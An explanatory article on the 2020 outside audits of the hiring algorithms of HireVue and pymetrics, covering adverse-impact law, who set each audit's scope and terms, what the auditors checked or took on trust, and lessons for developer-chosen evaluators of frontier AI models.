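# Vendor-commissioned audits of hiring algorithms and what they teach about AI evaluators chosen by developers

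## What were HireVue and pymetrics selling, and what is an audit of it?

A hiring algorithm is a computer program that scores or sorts job applicants, usually before anyone at the employer has met them. An algorithmic audit examines such a program to find out whether it does what its maker claims and whether it treats applicants fairly. In 2020 two sellers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, each opened a product to outside auditors. HireVue's auditor was ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, the author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Computer scientists at Northeastern University audited pymetrics under a contract between the university and the company. The companies that build the most capable AI models now mostly decide which outsiders may test those models, so the two hiring audits are evidence of how much such tests are worth.

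### The two products

Both products belong to the screening stage of hiring, in which an employer with a pile of applications decides whom to interview.

A candidate taking a HireVue assessment in 2020 recorded answers to interview questions on a webcam and played psychometric games, which are short tasks meant to measure mental traits. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) lists the eight scores the software produced: communication, team orientation, problem solving, willingness to learn, adaptability, dependability, drive for results and initiative, and cognitive ability. In the use ORCAA examined, candidates were ranked by these scores. Those at the top went on to an in-person interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a person reviewed those in between.

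This was HireVue's "pre-built" assessment. Its models predicted the score a trained human reviewer would have given an answer, or the result the candidate would have achieved in a psychometric test. HireVue also sold custom assessments, which predicted something the client cared about directly, such as sales or length of stay in the job. More than 100 companies had used the algorithm on over a million applicants, according to MIT Technology Review's *The AI hiring industry is under scrutiny* (2019), which took the figures from the Washington Post.

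The pymetrics product assessed applicants through games rather than an interview. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021), written by the four Northeastern auditors and four pymetrics employees, describes twelve games derived from peer-reviewed psychological studies. The games have no winners or losers, and pymetrics assessed how people played them. An employer had its current staff in a given job play the games and told pymetrics which of them performed well in that job. The company then built a model of how the high performers' play differed from other people's. Applicants played the same games, and the model sorted them into "Highly Recommended", "Recommended" and "Not Recommended", usually with cut-offs at the 70th and 50th percentiles of the scores. Between January and October 2020, pymetrics had more than 600 active client engagements.

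The two vendors measured applicants against different things, and each choice has a known weakness. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model built on current employees tends to favour people who resemble those the employer has already hired. General competencies avoid that problem, but a trait like "grit" has no direct measure, so one can only check a new test of it against older tests, which do not fully agree with each other. The paper concedes that better options are hard to find, because nobody has an objective measure of a good employee and human recruiters rely on the same subjective evaluations and skewed samples.

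### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Both vendors promised that their assessments would meet a standard from US employment law. Paretti (2025), in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, traces the standard to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The employer reserved its best-paid departments for people who had a high school diploma or could pass aptitude tests, and white employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to qualify. The Court held that a test that disproportionately screens out a protected group is unlawful, even without proof of intent to discriminate, unless the employer can show a business necessity for it. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A practice that looks neutral has an adverse impact (or "disparate impact") if it results in a substantially lower selection rate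 for a protected group.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible for Title VII, has a rule of thumb for what counts as "substantially" lower in its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who pass) divided by the rate of the group that passes most often. Federal agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). In ORCAA's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass, so the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93, which is above the threshold. The women's rate could fall to 60% before the ratio dropped below 0.8. When there are more than two groups, as with race, the lowest ratio is the one to check, and pymetrics calls it the minimum bias ratio.

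Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on very few people.

The rule's bigger limits lie in what it leaves unmeasured, above all whether the people who pass can do the job. An employer who screened applicants by lottery would, given enough of them, end up with a ratio close to 1. Evidence that a test has something to do with the job is a separate matter, called validity, and the guidelines accept three kinds of it:

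- data showing that scores go along with job performance
- a test whose content is representative of the work itself
- proof that the test measures a trait which the job requires

But an employer must provide such evidence only if the procedure has an adverse impact. Raghavan and colleagues observe that if a vendor keeps the ratio above 0.8, its clients have no legal need to validate the procedure. Clients may still want to know whether the product works, but then they have to negotiate for validation.

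A test with a passing ratio can also be unfair in several ways. It might pass equal shares of men and women but rank men accurately by their later performance and women almost at random, which psychologists call differential validity. Calculating the ratio also requires a cut-off, but HireVue's product ranked people. Even if two groups pass at the same rate, most of those who passed from one group can be at the bottom of the list, where an employer may never reach them. The EEOC warns in its guidelines that evidence good enough to justify pass/fail use of a test may not be good enough to justify ranking people with it.

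Disparities between combinations of groups can also go unnoticed, because the guidelines call for records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but not by the two together. In an invented case with 100 applicants from each of four groups, 80 white men, 64 white women, 64 Black men and 52 Black women pass. Men pass at 72% and women at 58%, a ratio of 0.81. White applicants also pass at 72% and Black applicants at 58%. Both ratios are above the four-fifths threshold, yet Black women pass at only 0.65 times the rate of white men.

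An impact ratio describes only the people whose scores went into it. Raghavan and colleagues contrast recent college graduates in Michigan applying for sales jobs with high school dropouts in New York applying to stock warehouses. The same assessment could show a disparity in one pool and none in the other. A pre-deployment test, which a vendor runs before any real applicant uses the system, is therefore a forecast, and its accuracy depends on how closely the test group resembles the actual applicants.

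The federal government has since moved away from this body of law. Paretti, relying on press reports, describes an internal memorandum under which the EEOC would close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the agency sent the White House a final rule for review that rescinds the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The change would leave liability under Title VII itself in place. In 2020, however, the four-fifths rule was the obvious standard for a vendor to adopt.

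### Why the vendors wanted audits

Employers are legally responsible for their hiring decisions, so a vendor that can show its tool is unbiased has something valuable to sell them, but showing this was difficult. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments, reading every white paper and watching the webinars. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias. Only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance in connection with their own product, and only three (HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire) named the four-fifths rule.

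HireVue and pymetrics were thus among the more forthcoming companies in the survey. The researchers noted that both described their methods of removing bias in some detail, and pymetrics had even published the code of its adverse impact tests. There was much less public evidence that the products worked. HireVue advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" on its website, but the researchers recorded no information there on how the company validated it. For pymetrics, they found one small case study. They added that vendors might be doing more in private, but outsiders could not check this.

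On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue for unfair and deceptive practices. EPIC alleged deception because HireVue denied using facial recognition but said that it analysed candidates' facial expressions, which by its own account made up 10% to 30% of a score. EPIC's *In re HireVue* relies on a broad definition from the commission, under which any technology that detects basic facial geometry counts as facial recognition. HireVue's denial could have been true under a narrower definition, limited to identifying people. EPIC alleged unfairness because candidates could not see their scores or learn the logic behind them, and it argued that this left them no meaningful way to challenge the result. It also accused HireVue of falling short of voluntary principles, one of which holds that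 nobody should deploy an AI system without adequately evaluating its purpose, benefits and risks. These were one side's allegations, but an outside audit is a fairly natural reply to the last of them.

Others shared EPIC's concern about facial analysis. Raghavan and colleagues cite several studies in which commercial systems made more errors for some racial groups than others and for one sex than the other. They also cite a review that doubted whether anyone can reliably read emotions from facial expressions, especially across cultures. Other critics worried about the effect on applicants with disabilities. Three US senators, Kamala Harris, Patty Murray and Elizabeth Warren, asked the EEOC to report on whether the practice was legal, and Illinois passed a law requiring employers to get applicants' consent before an AI system analysed their video interviews. According to ORCAA, HireVue had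 begun to phase out visual features before the audit started. In January 2021, the company announced that it would stop relying on facial analysis (EPIC, 2021).

We can only infer that these pressures led to the audits. The inference is fairly safe for pymetrics, because its contract with Northeastern provided for a report that the company planned to distribute to its clients. ORCAA gave a kinder explanation of its client HireVue's decision, and both explanations can be true. It said that most companies never undertake an independent audit, that HireVue had no obligation to, and that its choice to do so was evidence that it cared about fairness.

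### Who starts an audit, who pays and who grants access

The word "audit" covers arrangements that give the auditor very different amounts of freedom and of information.

| Kind of audit | Who starts it | Who pays | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The company | The company | The company, to its own staff |
| Commissioned | The company | The company | The company, to an outsider it has picked |
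| Cooperative | Company and auditor, by agreement | Open to negotiation | The company, including privileged access to code and data |
| Uninvited | An outsider | The outsider or its funders | Nobody; the auditor works from what is public or can be probed from outside |

"Cooperative audit" is the Northeastern team's own term. Earlier writers had distinguished internal audits, done by employees, from external audits, done by experts with no tie to the company and no special access to its systems. Wilson and colleagues fitted neither description because they were outsiders who read pymetrics' source code. Their audit was both cooperative and commissioned, since pymetrics paid for it through a grant to the university. HireVue's was a commissioned audit.

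Uninvited audits are the oldest model in this field. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender without the target companies' knowledge. The main strength of this approach is that a company unaware of an audit cannot prepare for it or negotiate over the questions. However, the auditor sees only the system's outputs. Even those are hard to get for hiring software, because vendors build their models for private clients out of sensitive employee data, so Raghavan and colleagues had to rely on websites instead. An auditor who wants to read the code needs the company's consent, which the company can refuse or grant with conditions.

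Much of the outside testing of AI depends on consent in the same way. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and an external evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests such a model or reviews the developer's claims about its safety. The evaluator might test whether the model could help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon, or whether its safeguards hold up against a user determined to get around them. Some of this work takes place before release, when an evaluator can reach the model only if the developer allows it. An evaluator that needs this permission is a developer-chosen evaluator. The developer usually describes the results in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards at release, and the evaluator may also publish its own account if the terms of access allow it.

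## What did HireVue's auditors examine, and who chose the scope?

ORCAA audited HireVue in April and May 2020 and dated its report 15 December. It called the audit "an extended conversation". Its staff asked people what could go wrong with the product, then discussed with HireVue how the company would address each concern. A second auditor, the psychologist Richard Landers, reviewed the science behind HireVue's tests the same year.

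### ORCAA's four steps

The first step was preparation. ORCAA settled which use of the product it would examine and read background documents from HireVue.

In the second step, ORCAA interviewed stakeholders, meaning people who work on the algorithm or are affected by it, and asked how it could fail and what a failure would mean for them. It spoke to HireVue's data science, psychology, legal and product teams, one of HireVue's clients, a researcher on AI fairness, and three organisations that represented applicants. Integrate Advisors represented neuro-atypical candidates, such as autistic people, while Jopwell and re:work represented minority candidates. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* that job candidates were interviewed too, but ORCAA's own list includes only the organisations representing them. Integrate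 Advisors had worked with HireVue before the audit, reviewing its interview questions and flagging wording that neuro-atypical candidates might misunderstand.

The third step was the "ethical matrix", a grid of stakeholders and their concerns. ORCAA and HireVue went through it together to decide which concerns were most pressing, so HireVue had a say in ranking the concerns about its own product. They gave priority to any concern that would threaten the algorithm's existence or be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder.

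For the fourth step, ORCAA met HireVue's experts, reviewed more documents on how the company builds and tests its models, and listed tasks for each priority concern. In TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, Jake Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, said that at this stage the firm translates people's worries into statistical tests or questions about the algorithm, and suggests fixes if it finds a problem.

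This method can reveal problems that no impact ratio would show, such as applicants who never finish the assessment. But the results depend heavily on whom the auditors interview and how candid the company is.

### Who chose the use case

ORCAA examined a single use case, pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, including those recruited on college campuses. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case because complex examples raise harder questions about fairness and are more instructive. According to Zuloaga in The Markup, HireVue had been open to any type of audit, ORCAA asked to focus on one use case to make the discussion concrete, and the two then chose the case together. *AI auditing* (2024), which looks at ORCAA and two other consultancies, attributes the scope to HireVue and treats this as a problem of independence.

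These accounts are mostly consistent. ORCAA wanted one case, preferably a hard one, and HireVue had at least a large part in choosing it. Appel defended the narrow focus to TechTarget, saying that fairness concerns differ by context, so an auditor has to pick one context to explore them deeply. If the result seems too narrow, he said, the answer may be to do more audits. That is a reasonable defence of auditing one case at a time, but it doesn't settle whether the audited company should help pick the case.

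The choice mattered because it left out custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or performance reviews. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a critique from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains that good reviews can partly reflect past bias in the workplace, and a model trained on them may learn that bias as if it were competence. Brookings concluded that ORCAA had not evaluated the kinds of model most likely to produce biased results. Pre-built assessments have a similar weakness, since they imitate the ratings of human reviewers, but HireVue at least trained those reviewers itself.

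ORCAA acknowledged that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that the use case was not necessarily common or representative of the business, although HireVue (2021) called it "a representative use case" in a press release. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said about 20% of customers used algorithmic scoring, according to Kahn (2021) in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*. The other customers had people review the videos.

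ORCAA also limited its validity check to whether the models accurately predicted reviewers' ratings and psychometric test results while upholding fair hiring standards. It concluded that "they do" but gave no figures. The audit did not examine whether people with high scores went on to do the job well.

### What ORCAA found

ORCAA's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also reported finding no operational risks for clients who used them.

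ORCAA mainly described the checks HireVue already had for differences in scores between groups. Before releasing a model, the company calculated impact ratios by gender, age, race and ethnicity. It considered a ratio above 0.8 reassuring only if the sample had at least 400 people, with 50 or more in each group. It also ran a significance test to see whether chance could explain the difference. If a model showed adverse impact on both tests, HireVue would not release it. If the evidence was mixed, HireVue would advise clients not to reject anyone based on the scores. The company also removed variables that correlated strongly with race, gender or age but added little to the prediction. It could do much less for religion and disability, because employers often don't collect the data.

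When several models showed no adverse impact, HireVue also checked whether any of them tended to rank one group above another, which the four-fifths rule doesn't cover. HireVue's checks go beyond what the law's rule of thumb requires. But ORCAA published no impact ratios for any HireVue assessment, so readers can learn the procedure but have to trust that it worked.

The audit's most concrete discovery came from an analysis it prompted, which showed that HireVue's software left videos unscored at different rates for different ethnic groups. The software first checked whether an answer had enough content, and sent inaudible or very short answers to a human reviewer. HireVue had added this check because it was concerned that scoring such answers by algorithm could disadvantage some groups. The check sent about 5% of all videos to a human reviewer. HireVue found that a key cause of the ethnic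 differences was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave disproportionately often.

HireVue then confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers to support accurate scoring, and let the algorithm score very short answers, which the original check had sent to human reviewers. This closed the gap in who got a human reviewer, but it is little evidence that the scores are fair. The change may be fine if the training data is as good as HireVue believed, but ORCAA reported no comparison between the scores these candidates got from people and from the algorithm.

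The study of accents was unfinished. HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers, but had not yet looked at regional accents among English speakers. It was also working with a transcription company to find out how accents might affect scores. ORCAA listed both tasks as in progress and gave no results.

Accents can still affect HireVue's scores, even though the company now scores interviews from text alone. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement*, its interview models ignore tone of voice and anything visible in the video, and an outside system, Rev.ai, turns speech into text. HireVue's undated *AI Readiness Guide* says that the average error rate of these transcripts is below 10% of words in English, and that the models do not consider accent. But the error rate could be much higher than average for some accents, and a wrong word in the transcript can change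 the score.

ORCAA's interviewees also worried about people who cannot or do not want to take the assessment. HireVue's past data contained "suggestive evidence" that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it, but the company had no data on people who gave up before they started. Even a perfect impact ratio could miss these differences, because it covers only people with scores. Zuloaga told Kahn that some groups may be more comfortable than others with having a machine assess an interview, so all of HireVue's data may contain a hidden selection bias. HireVue planned to survey job-seekers about this and to test messages encouraging candidates to finish.

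ORCAA's tables of remedies have 20 entries. HireVue had completed or begun six before the audit and had finished another four since. Five more were in progress, and the other five were only planned. The finished ones include a video showing candidates how the games work and an update that made scores less sensitive to arbitrary word choices, such as "soda" rather than "pop".

### What ORCAA checked and what it took on trust

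ORCAA said it took HireVue's word on two matters. It had not independently verified the status of the remedies, so "done since audit" next to the change for short answers means HireVue said the change had been made. It also accepted the company's assurances about data security because cybersecurity is not its field.

Critics and HireVue disagree about how much of the rest ORCAA tested for itself. According to Brookings, ORCAA examined only documentation and did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models. The Markup likewise reported that ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data. In HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), Zuloaga replied that HireVue "did not limit the information ORCAA had access to in any way". She said ORCAA had asked for several specific analyses of the data and models, and that her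 team had provided them all. She had told The Markup that ORCAA's approach focused on how the algorithm affects stakeholders.

Both sides can be right if HireVue's own staff ran the analyses and handed over the results. ORCAA's wording suggests this, since it wrote that "HireVue discovered" the cause of the gap in human review and that "HireVue found" the evidence on dropout. Under that arrangement, an auditor can ask any question but is unlikely to notice a mistake in the answer. HireVue's offer of unlimited access would also reveal little about the audit, because the access matters only to the extent that ORCAA used it.

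Frida Polli, chief executive of pymetrics, made the criticism more harshly in TechTarget, saying that ORCAA asked questions, HireVue answered them, and "nobody confirmed anything". She was promoting her own company's audit at the time, and she left out that ORCAA's questions led to the discovery about short answers. But she was right that ORCAA described no independent test of what HireVue told it.

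Parker responded that reading the code is not very important, because HireVue's software relies mostly on readily available tools from other companies. This is partly right, since an auditor can measure bias in a model's outputs without reading its code. Polli compared the process to testing a car's emissions without studying its engine. But an emissions tester needs the exhaust, and an auditor of a hiring algorithm likewise needs the applicants' scores. Parker's argument therefore doesn't explain why an auditor would leave the analysis of those scores to the company.

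### The second audit

HireVue's other auditor, Landers Workforce Science, is the consulting firm of Richard Landers, a professor at the University of Minnesota. His field is industrial-organizational psychology, the study of behaviour at work, and its practitioners design employment tests and check their validity. According to SIOP, the field's professional society, the firm mostly advises on or audits selection systems that use AI. The text that HireVue (2020) published under the heading "Executive Summary" is dated October 2020.

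Landers asked whether HireVue followed his profession's best practices, including the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines and two sets of professional standards. He covered more of the business than ORCAA did:

- job analysis, in which HireVue works out with a client which competencies a job requires
- the standard video interviews
- the games

HireVue measured 18 competencies at the time. Landers left out one category, technical skills and job knowledge. Like ORCAA, he focused on standard models.

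Landers worked from 983 pages of documents, presentations and training materials, and took the games and video interview as an applicant would. He spent 18 hours on the audit before drafting his report, half in meetings and half reading. (HireVue's chief psychologist, Mondragon (2021), counts all 18 as meetings in *Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of HireVue assessments*.) Reading 983 pages in nine hours would mean almost two pages a minute, but Landers also went back to the final documents while drafting and did not say how long that took. HireVue suggested factual corrections to his draft, and he revised it using his own judgement. He warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he had received.

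Landers was most impressed by the job analysis, in which he saw no evident weaknesses. He thought HireVue's work there was more extensive than that of most comparable companies he knew. His review of the tests themselves was favourable overall but included some pointed criticisms:

- **Agreement between human reviewers.** The interview models learn from reviewers' ratings. On one standard measure, the reviewers' agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on the competency, which Landers called "a bit lower than desirable". He cited earlier research that put the reliability of structured interviews at about 0.84, but noted that the two figures might not be comparable.
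- **Links to job outcomes.** HireVue reported an average correlation of 0.47 between its predictions and outcomes such as job performance and turnover, across 20 studies. Landers found the description of these outcomes too thin. In another study, a cosmetics retailer's sales rose after it adopted HireVue, but nothing in the study ruled out the stronger economy as the cause.
- **Gaps in the evidence for the games.** HireVue had no reliability data for its emotional intelligence games, and had never compared its game for impulse control with an existing measure of impulse control. One score that was meant to measure emotional stability seemed to be closer to a measure of extraversion.
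- **Reused data.** Many of HireVue's validity figures seemed to come from the same people whose data it had used to develop the scoring. Figures like these tend to look better than the results for new applicants.

The first of these criticisms also affects how much we can conclude from ORCAA's audit. ORCAA confirmed that the models predict the ratings trained reviewers would give. If reviewers often disagree, a model can accurately predict their average rating and still be a noisy measure of a trait such as adaptability.

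On bias, Landers reviewed HireVue's tables and saw no significant concerns about adverse impact at the cut-offs the company used. For interviews, the cut-off was the 34th percentile, so roughly two-thirds of candidates would pass, which makes the four-fifths rule easier to satisfy. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. At a cut-off that passes 66% of the higher-scoring group, about 54% of the other group pass, and the ratio of 0.83 satisfies the rule. At a cut-off that passes only 10% of the higher-scoring group, fewer than 6% of the other group pass, and the ratio falls to 0.57. We don't know that HireVue's scores had such a gap, and its methods were designed to shrink gaps like this. But in the use that ORCAA examined, employers ranked candidates and interviewed those at the top, so a stricter cut-off mattered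 more.

Landers recommended that HireVue study adverse impact in each customer's own applicants once an assessment was in use. Mondragon wrote in April 2021 that the company had introduced such studies "when technically feasible".

Overall, he concluded that HireVue "reaches or exceeds industry standards" for tests of this kind. He wrote that the audit had exposed no weaknesses that critically undermined the company's approach.

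### Comparing the two

| | ORCAA | Landers |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How could the algorithm fail the people it affects? | Does HireVue follow professional standards for employment tests? |
| Coverage | One use of pre-built assessments | Job analysis, standard video interviews and games |
| People consulted | HireVue staff and five outside parties | HireVue staff |
| Independent analysis of HireVue's data | None described | None described |
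| Statistics in the published text | Very few | Many, from HireVue's own studies |
| Follow-up on remedies | Relied on HireVue's word | None described |

Landers's audit is much more useful to readers. A client can learn from it which games lack evidence and ask HireVue about them, whereas ORCAA's readers mostly learn which procedures HireVue follows. But Landers consulted nobody outside the company, and his approach probably would not have led him to the applicants who drop out. The two audits complement each other fairly well, but both relied on HireVue for nearly all their evidence, and some of it was incomplete. HireVue said an independent panel of eminent psychologists had approved one set of studies, but Landers did not get the psychologists' names or the name of the organisation that took part.

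Ryan Carrier, who runs an organisation that trains AI auditors, thinks reports like HireVue's and pymetrics' shouldn't be called audits. He told HR Brew that they were "a consulting gig", and that a real audit requires independent standards, certified practitioners and no feedback loop to the company. His point about standards applies less to Landers, who measured HireVue against published professional standards, but Landers did give the company a chance for feedback by sending it his draft.

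HireVue hired both auditors, and neither published text discloses the fee or when the company paid it. Brookings argues that an auditor should be paid before delivering the results and have no other financial ties to the company. It considers ORCAA financially dependent on clients like HireVue in a way that university researchers are not. Landers has a university post, but in September 2021, the year after he wrote his report, HireVue (2021) announced that it was supporting a research fellowship for him. The fellowship would produce at least two scientific papers and help the company improve its games. HireVue did not disclose the amount. Parker called the fellowship a "logical extension of the work we've already undertaken". There is no evidence that Landers expected it when he wrote the report, which contains criticisms that an auditor seeking more work might have left out. Under the Brookings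 rule, though, he could not audit HireVue again while the company was funding his research.

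## How was the pymetrics audit set up, and what did it find?

Four Northeastern computer scientists, led by Christo Wilson, audited pymetrics by reading its source code and running their own tests on its data, whereas HireVue's auditors had relied on that company's own evidence. The Northeastern team also posted their contract online. But the contract limited them to checking one promise that pymetrics had chosen, that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

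### How pymetrics built a model

When an employer hired pymetrics, a pymetrics job analyst first asked what the job involved and how the employer measured performance in it. After the employer's staff had played the games, a pymetrics data scientist assembled three sets of players, which Wilson and colleagues (2021) describe.

| Dataset | Who is in it | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| In group | The employer's high performers in the job | Typically 50–100 | Showing the model what to look for |
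| Out group | Past players, sampled to resemble the likely applicants | About 10,000 in the contract's plan for the audit | Showing the model how other people play |
| Bias group | Past players who volunteered their gender and ethnicity, with the groups in equal proportions | Typically over 10,000 | Checking whether groups pass at similar rates |

The games produced 64 numbers, called features or traits, for each player. Thirteen of them came from one game, Balloons. Many players had missing values because they skipped part of a game or had a technical problem. The data scientist removed anyone who had missed more than two whole games and filled the remaining gaps with the median, the middle value among all players for that feature.

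Pymetrics then trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary that best separates two sets of examples, to tell the in group from the out group. The algorithm received no information about anyone's gender or race, but it could still learn to favour people who resembled the current staff. If most of the high performers were men, for example, it might reward a typically male way of playing the games.

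To deal with this, pymetrics used software that trained many candidate models on different combinations of features, scored the bias group with each one, and calculated its minimum bias ratio. Dropping a feature on which men and women differ can raise the ratio, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. pymetrics chose the model with the most predictive and least biased combination, using pass rates at the 70th percentile. The data scientist then tested that model at the two usual cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles. Company policy required a ratio of at least 0.8 at both.

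If no candidate model was accurate and fair enough, the job analyst went back to the employer to reconsider how it had picked its high performers. Pymetrics said that if this also failed, it released no model. It said it kept checking the ratio among real applicants after release (known as back-testing) and replaced any model that failed.

Pymetrics used the bias group to help choose the model and then to test it. A model chosen for doing well on one set of people will tend to do slightly worse on the next, so the ratio at release was probably a little optimistic.

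### The terms of the contract

The Northeastern team sees a cooperative audit as a trade in which the company opens its code and data to outsiders and gives up control over what they conclude. In return, the auditors protect its trade secrets and give up the chance to test the system without warning. The team hoped other companies would accept the same terms, so it set them with some care.

Northeastern University signed a research contract with pymetrics in March 2020 for a project running from 26 March to 31 July. The company agreed to pay $104,465 in three instalments, due at signing, on 30 April, and within 30 days of completion. No instalment depended on the audit's result. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues say in their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that they received all the money before they delivered their findings.

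The auditors had hesitated to take money because payment would raise legitimate concerns about their objectivity. They decided against working for free because it might set a precedent that only people with other funding could follow, and because graduate students were doing part of the work. As a compromise, they had pymetrics pay the university rather than them personally, which added some institutional oversight. This is a modest safeguard, since Wilson notes in *Algorithm Audits*, the web page where he posted the agreements, that the money still supported the audit team. The timing of the payment and its independence from the result matter more.

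The contract also let the auditors publish their findings without pymetrics' approval. The company would see any publication 30 days in advance and could have proprietary information (its source code, data and internal manuals) removed, but it could not otherwise edit the text or restrict its circulation. If the findings were negative, the company could use the 30 days to start fixing the problem, and the auditors would have to describe those efforts in what they published.

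The auditors borrowed the 30-day delay from computer security, where researchers commonly let a company fix a flaw before they reveal it so that attackers can't use it against users. In hiring, the delay mostly benefits the vendor, because revealing that a model is biased exposes nobody to a similar danger, and applicants would keep taking the assessment in the meantime. Still, a month is short, and pymetrics could not use the delay to suppress a finding.

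The auditors did all their analysis on a virtual computer that pymetrics set up and paid for. The contract required them to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's completion date and barred them from using it for anything else. These terms were a sensible way to protect the people who played the games, but deleting the data meant the auditors could not rerun their tests if new evidence later cast doubt on the results.

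Before Wilson could see the code, he had to sign pymetrics' Non-Competition Agreement. For six months after the project, it barred him from taking a job at a competitor where he would rely on pymetrics' confidential information, though he could still advise anyone on algorithmic fairness. The agreement protected the company's secrets but did not make the audit more independent, because Wilson could still go to work for pymetrics.

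The auditors also tried to stop the company from preparing for their tests. They spent a day with its staff at the start and asked only general questions. When they later needed technical help or extra datasets, they did not explain why, and pymetrics did not press them. By their account, the company knew beforehand only that the audit would cover the training and testing of the game-based models and that the auditors might use fake data.

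But the contract specifically described experiments in which the training data would be entirely, or 90%, white men, and this became one of the main tests. So pymetrics had seen at least one of the tests in writing. The secrecy was less complete than the auditors' account suggests, though this probably made little difference because the code was already in use with clients.

### What both sides agreed to leave alone

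Before the audit began, the auditors agreed not to question four of pymetrics' choices:

- the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness, and the minimum bias ratio as the way to measure it
- the categories of gender, race and ethnicity, which came from the EEOC
- the decision to look at each of these categories separately, without testing combinations such as Black women
- the practice of checking for bias after training a model, instead of building fairness into the training itself

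The third of these is the hardest to defend. According to the joint paper, pymetrics was interested in looking at combinations of gender and race. But the paper adds that improving the ratios for those groups might have meant releasing less accurate models, which could have led to a legal dispute because regulators did not ask for the improvement. That is a reason not to build models to such a standard, but it does not explain why the auditors couldn't measure the gaps. The calculation would have been easy, since they had each player's gender and ethnicity in the same dataset. Without it, the audit could not reveal any disadvantage to Black women that the separate ratios for gender and race hid.

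The auditors left out other matters because they lacked the expertise or the data. They did not examine whether the games measure what pymetrics says they do, or whether people who score well do the job well, because they considered this beyond their capabilities as computer scientists. pymetrics had given them a confidential presentation of its validation results, and they urged the company to publish it. They also excluded privacy, cybersecurity, a new set of numerical and logical games, and any model that pymetrics had customised for a client. Customisation could even include replacing the four-fifths rule with a different standard of fairness.

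The most important omission was back-testing. In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) promised that it debiased every algorithm before release and then frequently checked it on real applicants, because the applicant pool can strongly affect the results. The audit covered only the first promise. Yet the contract had provided for pymetrics to walk the auditors through an internal review that it usually carried out once a model had been live for 12 months, which sounds like the same process as back-testing. The auditors do not explain why the audit left this out. An audit of back-testing could have looked at how real applicants fared. Fortune's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026) later reported troubling results on that question.

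### Reading the code and trying to cheat it

The audit took Wilson's team three months, according to HR Brew. Data scientists at pymetrics filled in a notebook, a document that combines computer code with its results, for every model they built. The company gave the team a blank template and seven notebooks from finished projects. It had picked five of the seven at random from the previous six months, and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. The seventh came with its underlying data, and the auditors spent most of their time on that one.

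The auditors first read the code to check whether it did what the company's documents described. They found that it correctly calculated the minimum bias ratio for seven groups: men, women, and Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and multiracial people. The notebook also displayed the results prominently to the data scientist, more than once. All the finished notebooks used consistent code except the one with the client's changes.

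The auditors also checked for direct discrimination, meaning the use of a person's gender or race to calculate the score, and found none. The data for the in group and the out group contained no demographic information and no obvious stand-ins for it, such as zip codes. Before training, the notebook showed the data scientist which traits correlated with gender or ethnicity, and the data scientist could exclude the worst ones by hand.

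In the next test, the auditors acted as a dishonest employer and tried to make pymetrics' software produce a biased model and report it as fair. Such an employer might supply data only from white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and submit the results as those of 50 people. The auditors assumed that the employer could invent any data for the in group, which they acknowledged was more freedom than a cheating employer would realistically have.

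The auditors' attempts to get a biased model by supplying fake data, as a dishonest employer might, all failed. Every route through the notebook led to the bias test. With some of the fake data, the search found no model that satisfied the four-fifths rule, and the process stopped. With the rest, it found a compliant model, presumably by dropping the features on which the white men in the in group stood out. This is the most convincing result of the audit, because a mistake in the design of the software could easily have produced a different one. But the auditors tampered only with what an employer supplies. They did not examine what would happen if the bias group, on which the whole test depends, were misleading.

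The software also had a gap that testing with fake data could not reveal. A data scientist could train a model, skip the bias test and upload the model for real use. The system that ran the live models did not repeat the test, because pymetrics assumed that its data scientists were trustworthy.

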